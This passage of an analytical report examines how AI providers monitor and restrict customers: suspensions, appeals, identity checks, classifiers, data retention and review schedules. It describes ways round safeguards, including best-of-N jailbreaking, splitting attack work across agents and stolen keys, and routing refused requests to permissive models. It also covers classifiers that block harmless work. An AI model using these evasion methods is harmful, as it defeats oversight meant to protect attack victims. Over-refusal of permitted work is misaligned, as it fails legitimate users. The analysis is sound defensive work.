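A provider can respond to a change without ending all access. If Tarn starts client work without permission, the provider could limit Tarn to work on its own systems while reviewing the new service. The provider should suspend a stolen account immediately, even though this also locks out the real customer. If Tarn lied on its application, removal makes more sense, because the provider can no longer trust the rest of the form.

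The public rules don't commit either company to such a graduated approach. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal, and Anthropic must give notice only if the programme terms require it. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business.

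This discretion is useful in an emergency, when arguing with a suspected attacker would waste time, but it is harder to justify in a dispute over paperwork. If a security team suddenly lost access while removing an intruder from a hospital's network, the suspension could help the intruder.

OpenAI also removes access when a customer stops meeting its security conditions. An individual loses Daybreak approval by turning off the required account protection or no longer having a suitable hardware key. According to OpenAI, even someone who fixes the problem has to verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. This is strict for someone who has only lost a key, although having a spare prevents the problem.

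#### Appeals and identity checks

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public rules describe an independent appeal. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, but its help page has no instructions for challenging a removal.

Customers can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical issue in its verification process had led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts, and it apologised. The affected users had to reapply under the current requirements. OpenAI did not disclose what had gone wrong or how many people it affected. Rechecking users was reasonable if their original approvals were unsound, as some may have been, but users with valid approvals also had to reapply because of OpenAI's mistake.

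Anthropic has a separate identity check for flagged accounts, which is not limited to cybersecurity. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a policy due to take effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic may ask a user for a scan of a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a facial geometry template (a set of facial measurements). A spokesperson said the check applied only to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

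Such a check should work well against impostors. A thief who has taken over an account will struggle to produce the owner's passport and a matching face, and someone with hundreds of false accounts would need hundreds of convincing identities. The check would do little about Tarn's client work, because the founders would pass easily and proof of identity doesn't show what they are using the model for.

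The check also requires people whom Anthropic flags by mistake to give sensitive data to Persona, the company that runs it, to clear their names. Users had already criticised Persona's data retention policies. Someone who can't or won't share that data may lose an appeal they deserved to win. Anthropic could offer another route, such as a video call or confirmation from an employer, though either would be slower and easier to fake.

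### Wrongful blocks and the alternatives

Customers can also have individual requests refused. In April 2026, security practitioner Helton (2026) described in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a policy violation. AppSec Santa (2026) reports a refusal to help analyse malicious code that stole login tokens from developers' computers. Defenders need to know which files such code reads and where it sends them, but a criminal who wants to copy the code needs the same information.

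Helton applied to Anthropic's programme and was approved within days. Claude then wrote ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, although the approval email prohibited it. Helton concluded that the verification wasn't very robust. This was one person's test, months before Anthropic introduced its current tiers, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work now. But it shows that a provider can block harmless requests and allow prohibited ones at the same time, so simply loosening or tightening the safeguards won't fix both problems.

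Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that approved customers may still be wrongly blocked, and both invite reports. Anthropic's approval email links to a form for suspected false positives. OpenAI asks for the exact error message and a short description, but tells customers not to send exploit targets or confidential data unless it asks for them. This restriction protects the customer's secrets, but it may also exclude the details that would prove the request was legitimate.

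A blocked customer can try another model or provider. Helton received an error message with a suggestion to switch to an older Claude model. Tarn could also apply to the other provider, and neither company's public rules describe a way to warn the other about customers it has removed. Sharing such warnings would make it harder for a criminal to move between providers, but the other provider could then also reject a customer who was removed by mistake.

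Tarn could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no provider can block a request or withdraw access. It would have to maintain the system itself and might get weaker results. If the downloadable model is nearly as good, removing a malicious customer mainly inconveniences it, and the provider can no longer monitor what it does. Removal is more useful if the provider's model can do something the alternatives can't.

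Removal hurts honest customers because they lose that same advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and technology, but now also need access to the best models. If Tarn's rival has that access and Tarn doesn't, the provider has influenced which of them wins clients. Published criteria and a real appeals process would make this power easier to accept.

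### The Pentagon's objection to a provider's control

A provider can enforce continuing obligations only if it keeps some control over the model after selling access. The US Department of Defense has treated that control as a danger in itself.

The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of military work.

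In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

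On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. In mid-November the September ruling still stood. Both rulings can stand for now because the designations rest on different laws. A court can accept that a supplier's control creates a risk and still object if officials use that risk as a pretext to punish the supplier for its views.

The government's worry is reasonable up to a point. An army that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the model will work the next day, and a provider could disrupt the operation by changing its safeguards or withdrawing access. Commercial customers have a similar problem, which the government can also cause. In June, they lost access to two Claude models after a government order on foreign nationals.

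Still, there are reasons for a provider to keep some say after the sale. Microsoft could disable services for Unit 8200 only because it still controlled them. If a provider hands over a copy that runs entirely on the customer's computers, the customer no longer has to fear a sudden cut-off, but the provider loses its best means of noticing and stopping misuse. A buyer that wants full control can look for a supplier willing to sell on those terms, without labelling one that refuses as a security risk.

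For customers like Tarn, a contract can deal with much of the problem. It could let the provider cut off access immediately when there are signs of an attack or a stolen account, but require reasons and perhaps 30 days' notice in a dispute over ownership or paperwork. The military dispute is harder to settle this way because the two sides disagreed about which uses Anthropic could forbid, and a longer notice period would only have postponed that argument.

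## How can a provider notice that a customer's use has changed?

If a customer doesn't report a change, the provider can look at what the customer asks the model to do, when and where it sends those requests, or what other people say about it. The requests contain the most detail, but a provider that checks them one by one will miss changes that show only when it looks at several together.

### Screening each request

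The simplest form of monitoring uses a classifier, usually a small model trained to recognise prohibited content, to score each request as it arrives. If the score is too high, the provider refuses the request. Otherwise the model answers, and the classifier may score the answer too. The provider can then delete the request and the answer immediately, so screening works even under zero data retention.

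It is also fast enough to stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it, and a blocked request can start a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not accuse the researchers of intending harm.

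Many harmful projects, though, consist of harmless-looking requests. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude for seemingly mundane tasks (looking up suppliers, requesting quotes and drafting tender documents) to get around European trade controls. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The classifier normally receives the conversation so far with each request, but not the customer's other conversations.

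Attackers can also simply keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts does little to stop an attacker who keeps trying, unless the provider notices that the same account has failed dozens of times.

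### Looking across sessions and accounts

To find patterns, the provider has to keep each prompt and answer, along with the time, the account and the API key used. Software then groups requests that seem related, for example because they share an account, a network address or a passage of text. It puts the requests in each group in order and scores the group as a whole. A high score triggers an alert.

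A provider needs stored data to notice a change in use because nobody can tell in advance which requests will matter later. If the provider has deleted a customer's Monday question about a company's software, it can't connect that question with the customer's Thursday question about remote access.

Comparing accounts can reveal even more. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of a campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, and that they put the same fixed instruction into each request. That would look like a customer's favourite instruction if it appeared in only one account, but its use across thousands strongly suggests a single operator. Conversely, one account that looked like a single user's was a reseller's, and it relayed tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days.

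#### An operation against about 50 organisations

The clearest illustration is an espionage operation in Anthropic's threat report, which came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic attributes the operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of them computing undergraduates. They targeted roughly 50 organisations, including several governments and energy, finance and healthcare companies. They took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and got into a retailer's live systems.

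The group divided its work into separate streams, such as studying foreign government networks, looking for flaws in security products and collecting public military documents. A lead AI agent also split tasks among many agents working in parallel. One agent's requests might have looked like ordinary software testing and another's like tidying a database. Someone who could read both and see that they concerned the same victim would have had a much better chance of recognising a break-in.

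The operators saved their target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could start where the last had stopped. This probably makes the sessions of such an operation easier to link, because the same names recur. But Anthropic does not explain how it found the group or how long the group had been active by then. The case is good evidence that single requests can hide a large operation, but much weaker evidence that stored data would have exposed it quickly.

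### The dispute over stored data

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day storage of prompts and answers a condition of using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for organisations that had zero data retention. The terms for its other models did not change. If a customer used the two models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the data stayed in that cloud.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the data. If the automated systems flagged a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted all other data after 30 days unless the law required keeping it.

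Many regulated businesses still found the rule hard to accept. When a bank lets another supplier store its data, it may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms also handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may read, so letting a reviewer at Anthropic read them was a problem, however carefully Anthropic chose its reviewers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and cites the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR doesn't forbid suppliers from storing data for 30 days, so the obstacle was probably often the work and legal risk of allowing it.

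In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The company still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

#### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not do the same. On 19 August, about a week after that report, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI accepted Anthropic's argument that some risks appear only across several interactions, but proposed that its staff should never see the conversations.

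The customer can store the data on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems analyse related requests together. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can then restrict the customer's access. A customer who thinks the restriction is a mistake can share the conversations in an appeal.

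OpenAI's developer documentation now lists both forms. It also gives OpenAI a stronger power to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models, if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing beforehand. Although this is fair to honest customers, it gives a dishonest customer time to stop or go elsewhere.

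#### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that more than 100 companies, including several of the largest US banks, helped to design. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The software sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

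The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The main changes were in who keeps the data and who reviews the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of the window. The length matters because an attacker who takes one step every six weeks would never have two steps in a 30-day window.

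While Anthropic finished the system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep the data on their own servers. Some customers may therefore have gone nearly three months without the monitoring that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have judged these customers to be low-risk, but the loss of business probably also influenced its decision.

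In the public beta, each alert becomes a "Safety Case" that security staff can load into their usual monitoring tools. It does not contain prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data is in the customer's storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, rather than Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
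|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer |
| What software analyses | 30 days of prompts and answers | Related requests over time | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| Who sees the flags | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read flagged content | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |

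The customer's encryption keys limit what people can read more than what software can read, because the monitoring system has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them. A customer that controls the storage could presumably delete the logs or withdraw the key, so the provider should suspend access to the model if the monitoring software can no longer read the data.

### Who acts on a flag?

Sending flags to the customer works well against stolen credentials, because the customer wants to stop the thief, can easily ask its staff whether they sent a request, and can cancel the key.

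Anthropic's threat report shows how much damage a stolen key can do. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An activist relied entirely on stolen keys in a month-long campaign against 42 targets, including European political parties, news media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. A third attacker took an AI vendor's keys and went on to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

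The activist's software rotated between keys, which blended the attacks into the owners' normal traffic and would have left only part of the campaign in each owner's records. Anthropic's announcement does not state whether its software can connect a suspicious session in one customer's storage with a similar session in another's. If it can't, a thief who spreads an attack across ten customers' keys would leave about a tenth of the pattern in each customer's storage, possibly too little to raise an alert.

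Alerting the customer should also help against a rogue employee, because the employer usually wants to know, as the sheriff in Bibb County did. The customer holds the prompts, so its investigators can read what the employee asked. In a firm of three people, however, the rogue employee may well be the one who opens the alert.

The design is much weaker when the organisation itself has changed purpose. If Tarn Security's new owner decided to use the company's access to break into competitors' systems, the alerts would go to people who work for that owner. Likewise, Unit 8200 would have learned nothing new if Microsoft had sent it alerts about its own growing archive.

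The platform for life-science researchers had used a zero-retention service to hide its content. In the September report, Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires data retention and signals about accounts and institutions. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does retain data, but if a platform like that one qualified for it, the platform's operators would receive the warnings about themselves.

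Anthropic has good reasons for keeping its reviewers out. It says that many customers work under rules about who may see certain information, and that their own staff already have the training and clearance. It acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Anthropic also still chooses which organisations are eligible and screens each request, so a customer whose use has changed can't do whatever it likes.

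Those reasons justify withholding the content from Anthropic, but not the category and severity, since OpenAI plans to receive both without any content. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta mentions Anthropic receiving the category or severity. Without them, Anthropic might not learn that a bank had suddenly begun to generate serious cyber alerts.

OpenAI's signal is also limited. Tarn is approved for offensive security work, so an alert marked "cyber" would not show whose servers Tarn was testing. OpenAI would have to ask for the conversations, and Tarn could refuse or send only the innocent ones. The signal is most useful when a customer moves into a category it has no reason to be in.

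A provider could combine the two designs. A serious alert would go to the customer first, and the provider would get its category and severity only if the customer hadn't explained it within, say, three days. Customers would then handle most stolen keys without involving the provider. A dishonest customer could reply that everything was fine, but that would be harder to maintain after ten alerts of the same kind.

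### Adding up small changes

Alerts are designed to catch particular kinds of misuse. A provider may also want to know when a customer's work has gradually shifted, even if none of it breaks a rule. An alarm that compares each week with the one before is a poor way to detect this.

Suppose 2% of a software company's requests concern offensive security when the provider approves the company, and that share then rises by one percentage point a week. An alert that triggers only when the share rises by more than three points in a week will never trigger, even if offensive security eventually accounts for most of the company's requests.

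The cumulative-sum rule, a standard method from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses instead. The provider chooses a level it can tolerate, here 3%, and keeps a running total of how far each week goes over it:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3).

Here xₜ is the share in week t, in percent, and Sₜ is the running total. The alarm triggers when Sₜ exceeds a limit, set here at 5 points. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative, so weeks with a low share can't offset a later rise.

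| Week | Share of offensive-security requests | Rise since previous week | Excess over 3% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6% | 1 | 3 | **6** |

The alarm sounds in week four, when the share is still only 6%.

A simpler alarm that sounds whenever the share exceeds 5% would also have gone off in week four. But if the share rises to 4% and stays there, the simple alarm never sounds, while the running total grows by one point a week and passes the limit in week six. After a single busy week at 7%, the simple alarm sounds at once, but the running total reaches only 4 and then falls back to zero as the share returns to normal. The running total is therefore better for detecting a new line of business without raising an alarm over a one-off project.

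It still depends on good settings. A lower limit catches drift sooner but produces more false positives, especially among small customers. If a company makes 200 requests a week and 2% are offensive, that is only four requests, and chance alone will typically move the share by about a percentage point. The provider also has to base the tolerated level on the use it approved. If it recalculates the level from the last few weeks, it will come to tolerate the drift, just as it does when it compares each retrained model only with the previous version.

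The provider also has to choose a measure that changes when the customer's use does. Nearly all of Tarn's requests concern offensive security both before and after it takes on clients, so the share of such requests barely changes. The number of different organisations whose systems Tarn tests would be a much better indicator. If Tarn normally works on five web domains, all registered to Tarn, and then adds two unfamiliar ones a week, a running total of the new domains would soon pass any sensible limit. A reviewer could then ask who owns them.

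### Keeping counts instead of conversations

Detecting a change in use takes much less data than searching for attacks. Software can label each request as it comes in, add it to a weekly count for that label, and delete the text. The provider could keep those counts for years, and they would show a change like Tarn's, spread over many months, far better than 30 days of conversations would.

Zero data retention may already allow a provider to keep a count of the labels its classifiers assign. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's monitoring logs can hold prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and zero data retention excludes customer content from those logs. A count of labels contains no prompts, but a provider should still tell customers that it keeps one.

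A summary of a customer's use can reveal confidential information even if it omits the details. "Offensive security rose from 2% to 6% since March" reveals no code or targets. But if a drug company's summary showed a sudden interest in one rare disease, a competitor could guess what the company was developing. Broad categories reduce this risk but make the summary less informative.

Counts also cover only the categories that the provider chose in advance. If the provider creates a better label in June, it can apply it to stored conversations from May but not to requests it has deleted. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harmful uses. Weekly totals for "biology" could hardly have separated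 these efforts.

A provider could reasonably use long-lived counts to detect that a customer's use has changed and short-lived conversations to see how. When a count triggers an alarm under a system like OpenAI's, the provider would still need the customer's permission to read any conversations. But it could then ask the customer to confirm its original application without reading them.

### News, tips and complaints

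Sometimes the requests look normal because the important fact is who is making them. Anthropic removed an account in the Central African Republic used to write scripts, posts and contracts for a local radio station. Most of the material looked like the work of a regular local journalist, but the user spoke Russian, and Anthropic concluded that they worked for a covert influence operation directed by the Russian state.

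Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic and the outside researchers each had information the other lacked. The researchers knew who had founded and paid for the radio station, and Anthropic could compare that with activity on its own service.

Useful outside information may already be public or known to reporters, as the cases of Unit 8200 and the Florida wildlife police showed. For a customer like Tarn, a provider could automate searches of company registers and watch the customer's website for new services. If Tarn wants clients, it will probably advertise, and "we test your systems" on its homepage would be stronger evidence than anything in its requests.

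Tips and complaints tend to arrive late, because somebody usually has to notice harm first. They can also be wrong or malicious. A competitor of Tarn's could easily send an anonymous accusation, so a complaint should normally lead to a review rather than a suspension. Few outsiders watch small firms like Tarn, so tips and complaints about them are rare.

### What a single provider can't see

None of this works for a downloadable model that the customer runs on its own computers, or for work the customer sends to another company.

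A network of more than 20 dating apps shows how easily a business can divide its work among AI providers. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had played more than 4,700 invented characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people, although the operator advertised its service as fully human. A different company's model suggested replies for the real people the operator had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other providers, since providers can see the whole business only by sharing information.

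Change detection also fails when a customer splits its work between providers. If the software company in the earlier example sends all its new offensive work to a second provider, the share of such work at the first stays at 2% and doesn't trigger the alarm. The second provider has no earlier record to compare with and sees only a new customer that does a lot of security work. To notice the change, each provider would need to know about the customer's traffic at the other, and an honest customer would have good reason to object to that.

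The platform for life-science researchers already had a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned its accounts in May, the operator returned within days and later changed the service to route biology requests to more permissive models. Before each new version, the operator ran a test that failed if a request that Claude normally rejects reached Claude. With those requests going to other models, the classifier that had started the investigation would have had nothing to block.

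## What does continuing oversight cost, and how often should checks be repeated?

Even if no customer misbehaves, a provider has to pay for computing power to screen requests, storage for the ones it keeps, and staff to read alerts. Monitoring also burdens customers with paperwork, lost privacy and undeserved refusals. Companies publish figures for only a few of these burdens, and the most detailed figures are for computing.

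### Computing, storage and privacy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of rules, the "constitution". The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

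Later designs use much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs on a scale where the earlier system's computing use is 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Share of ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
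| A cheap classifier first, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design reuses numbers that the model computed while writing its answer. In the researchers' example, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which clears nearly all of it.

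If the earlier system added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, a system that costs 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A provider that spends $100 million a year running its models would pay about $1 million for screening instead of nearly $24 million. The provider pays this first but can recover it through its prices.

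Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement because the two rates come from different measurements. In Cunningham's own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The new system seems no easier to break than the earlier one. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier system. At the old rate, they would have found about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

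Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. The customer pays its cloud company for storing, reading, writing and moving the data, and also supplies the staff who review the flags. For most customers, staff time probably costs more than storage, because text takes up little space.

It is much harder to put a price on privacy. Some firms went without Anthropic's strongest models rather than accept 30 days of storage, and CX Today reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. Some of these firms may have felt that the law left them no choice, but any that were free to choose valued privacy more than the better model. Storing less can also lead to more mistakes. VKTR reports that Anthropic wanted the 30 days partly to reduce false positives, which makes sense because a strange request may look ordinary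 to someone who can see the rest of the project.

### Harmless users who get blocked

The 0.05% refusal rate is for a classifier that covers a narrow set of weapons. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with much broader safeguards, covering cybersecurity and most of biology. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the broader safeguards probably interrupted far more people.

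Many of these interruptions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, to lower the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the government's order in June, it added a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

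These blocks affect some users far more than others, which an average doesn't show. An accountant might never see one, whereas Fable 5 initially blocked almost every question about biology. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Virologists and drug designers still couldn't use Fable 5 for professional research, though Anthropic has introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on some other models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge.

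Anthropic argues that more precise safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument if users know when they have been switched to the weaker model, because a biologist who knowingly got its answer was no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out. But users could not at first see when safeguards against helping to develop rival frontier models had affected an answer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible, but warned that false positives might rise as it refined its classifiers.

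Users sometimes pay for requests that are blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a request blocked before any answer appears is free if the cybersecurity classifier stopped it. The user pays if the biology classifier stopped it, or if it was blocked for copying the model or developing frontier models. If a weaker model then answers, the user also pays for that answer, with a credit for part of the extra processing.

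Charging for refusals discourages attackers who try hundreds of variations of one prompt. Anthropic chose to charge in the categories where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes, but harmless users are still charged when a classifier wrongly refuses their prompts. Refunding users who successfully report a false positive would keep most of the deterrent, because attackers are unlikely to ask for a refund.

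### Why most alarms are false

Human review becomes expensive when high-risk accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them high-risk, and a monitor that flags 90% of the high-risk accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

At 15 minutes each, the flags take about 2,500 hours to review, which is well over a year of work for one person. The provider would need 63 full-time reviewers if it ran the monitor from scratch every week.

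Catching more of the high-risk accounts hardly changes this. A monitor that caught all 100 would add ten correct flags to the existing 10,000. Reducing the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the work by about 90%, but a quick automatic check is rarely that precise.

A second, more careful stage can do this with fewer resources because it has to examine only about 1% of the accounts. If it keeps 90% of the high-risk accounts it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the provider can also loosen the first stage so that it catches 99% of high-risk accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

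| | One stage | Two stages | Two stages, looser first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk accounts that reach a reviewer | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| Harmless accounts that reach a reviewer | 9,999 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 29% | 8% |
| Hours of human review | 2,522 | 70 | 272 |

The ordinary two-stage system saves 97% of the reviewers' time but misses nine high-risk accounts. With the looser first stage, the provider finds almost as many high-risk accounts as it did with one stage, and reviewers do about a ninth of the work. If one missed account could lead to a disaster, the extra 200 hours are well worth spending.

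These figures assume that the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less similar to a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other, which probably helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well. A provider that monitors accounts could get a similar benefit by using different evidence at each stage, such as requests first and then payment details and company records. If both stages use only the requests, a cover story that fools the first may well fool the second.

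False flags also burden customers, not just reviewers. Answering a short question would take 200 harmless customers a few minutes each, but if the provider suspends them first, some may lose contracts. A flag that is correct 29% of the time justifies asking a question, but usually doesn't justify cutting off access.

### The best interval between full reviews

A full review of a customer, including its owner, services and security, costs much more than screening a request, so the provider has to choose how often to repeat it. *Inspection Policies* (Nakagawa, 2005) addresses a much older version of this problem, in which equipment such as a hospital's standby generator or a missile in storage can fail without anyone noticing until the next check. More frequent checks cost more but reduce the time a failure goes unnoticed.

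Use drift can be just as hidden. Let c be the cost of one review and T the number of years between reviews, so that reviews cost c/T a year. Let λ be the chance per year that a customer's use becomes high-risk, and h the harm that such a customer does per year until somebody notices. If the change is equally likely at any time between two reviews, it lasts T/2 years on average before the next one. The expected yearly cost per customer is therefore

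c/T + λhT/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c / λh).

Suppose a review costs $200, 2% of customers drift each year, and an undetected change does $100,000 of harm a year. The best review interval is then T = √(400 / 2,000) ≈ 0.45 years, or about 5.4 months. At that interval, the provider spends about $447 a year per customer on reviews and expects the same amount in harm from undetected drift, for a total of $894 a year. With yearly reviews, the total would be $1,200. If the harm is $10 million a year instead, the best interval falls to about 16 days.

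Because of the square root, the review interval changes proportionally less than the harm or the drift rate. Harm that is 100 times greater calls for reviews only ten times as often, and a customer who becomes four times as likely to drift, perhaps after a change of owner, needs reviews twice as often.

For ordinary accounts, the formula gives a best interval of almost nine years, assuming only 0.005% of them become high-risk each year and the other figures stay the same. Reviewing a million accounts every 5.4 months would cost about $447 million a year, nearly all of it spent reviewing harmless people. Full reviews therefore suit programmes for vetted customers with unusual access, while automatic monitoring is better for everyone else.

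#### Reviews that miss things

Suppose each review finds only half of the changed customers, and that each one gives a fresh chance of finding the rest. On average it then takes two reviews to find a change. The delay is T/2 until the first review plus another T until the second, or 3T/2 in total. The best interval becomes

T = √(2c / 3λh),

which is about 3.1 months in the first example. The yearly cost rises from $894 to about $1,549.

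At that price, a review that found every change would be worth up to $600, three times the cost of the one that finds half. Reviewing more often helps only if the second review can find what the first one missed. If the provider sends the same questionnaire each time and Tarn Security gives the same false answer, reviewing Tarn twice as often doesn't help. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out exact schedules for tests that take time and can miss faults, but changing the schedule won't help if the review leaves out the necessary question.

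### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats harm as building up steadily, but catastrophic harm may happen all at once. A customer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected harm of $10 million a year, for which the formula gives a review interval of 16 days. An attack on the third day would come before the next review, and the provider may be unable to pay for the damage. The provider should not grant access this dangerous without safeguards that can block an attack immediately.

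The provider also may not pay for the harm, since most victims of a cyberattack are neither the AI company nor its customer. If the provider expects to bear only 1% of the damage, through lawsuits or lost business, the review interval that is best for the provider is ten times too long. In the first example, it would review customers every four and a half years instead of every 5.4 months. This is a strong reason for governments to set a minimum review frequency for the riskiest access, or to make providers pay for more of the harm.

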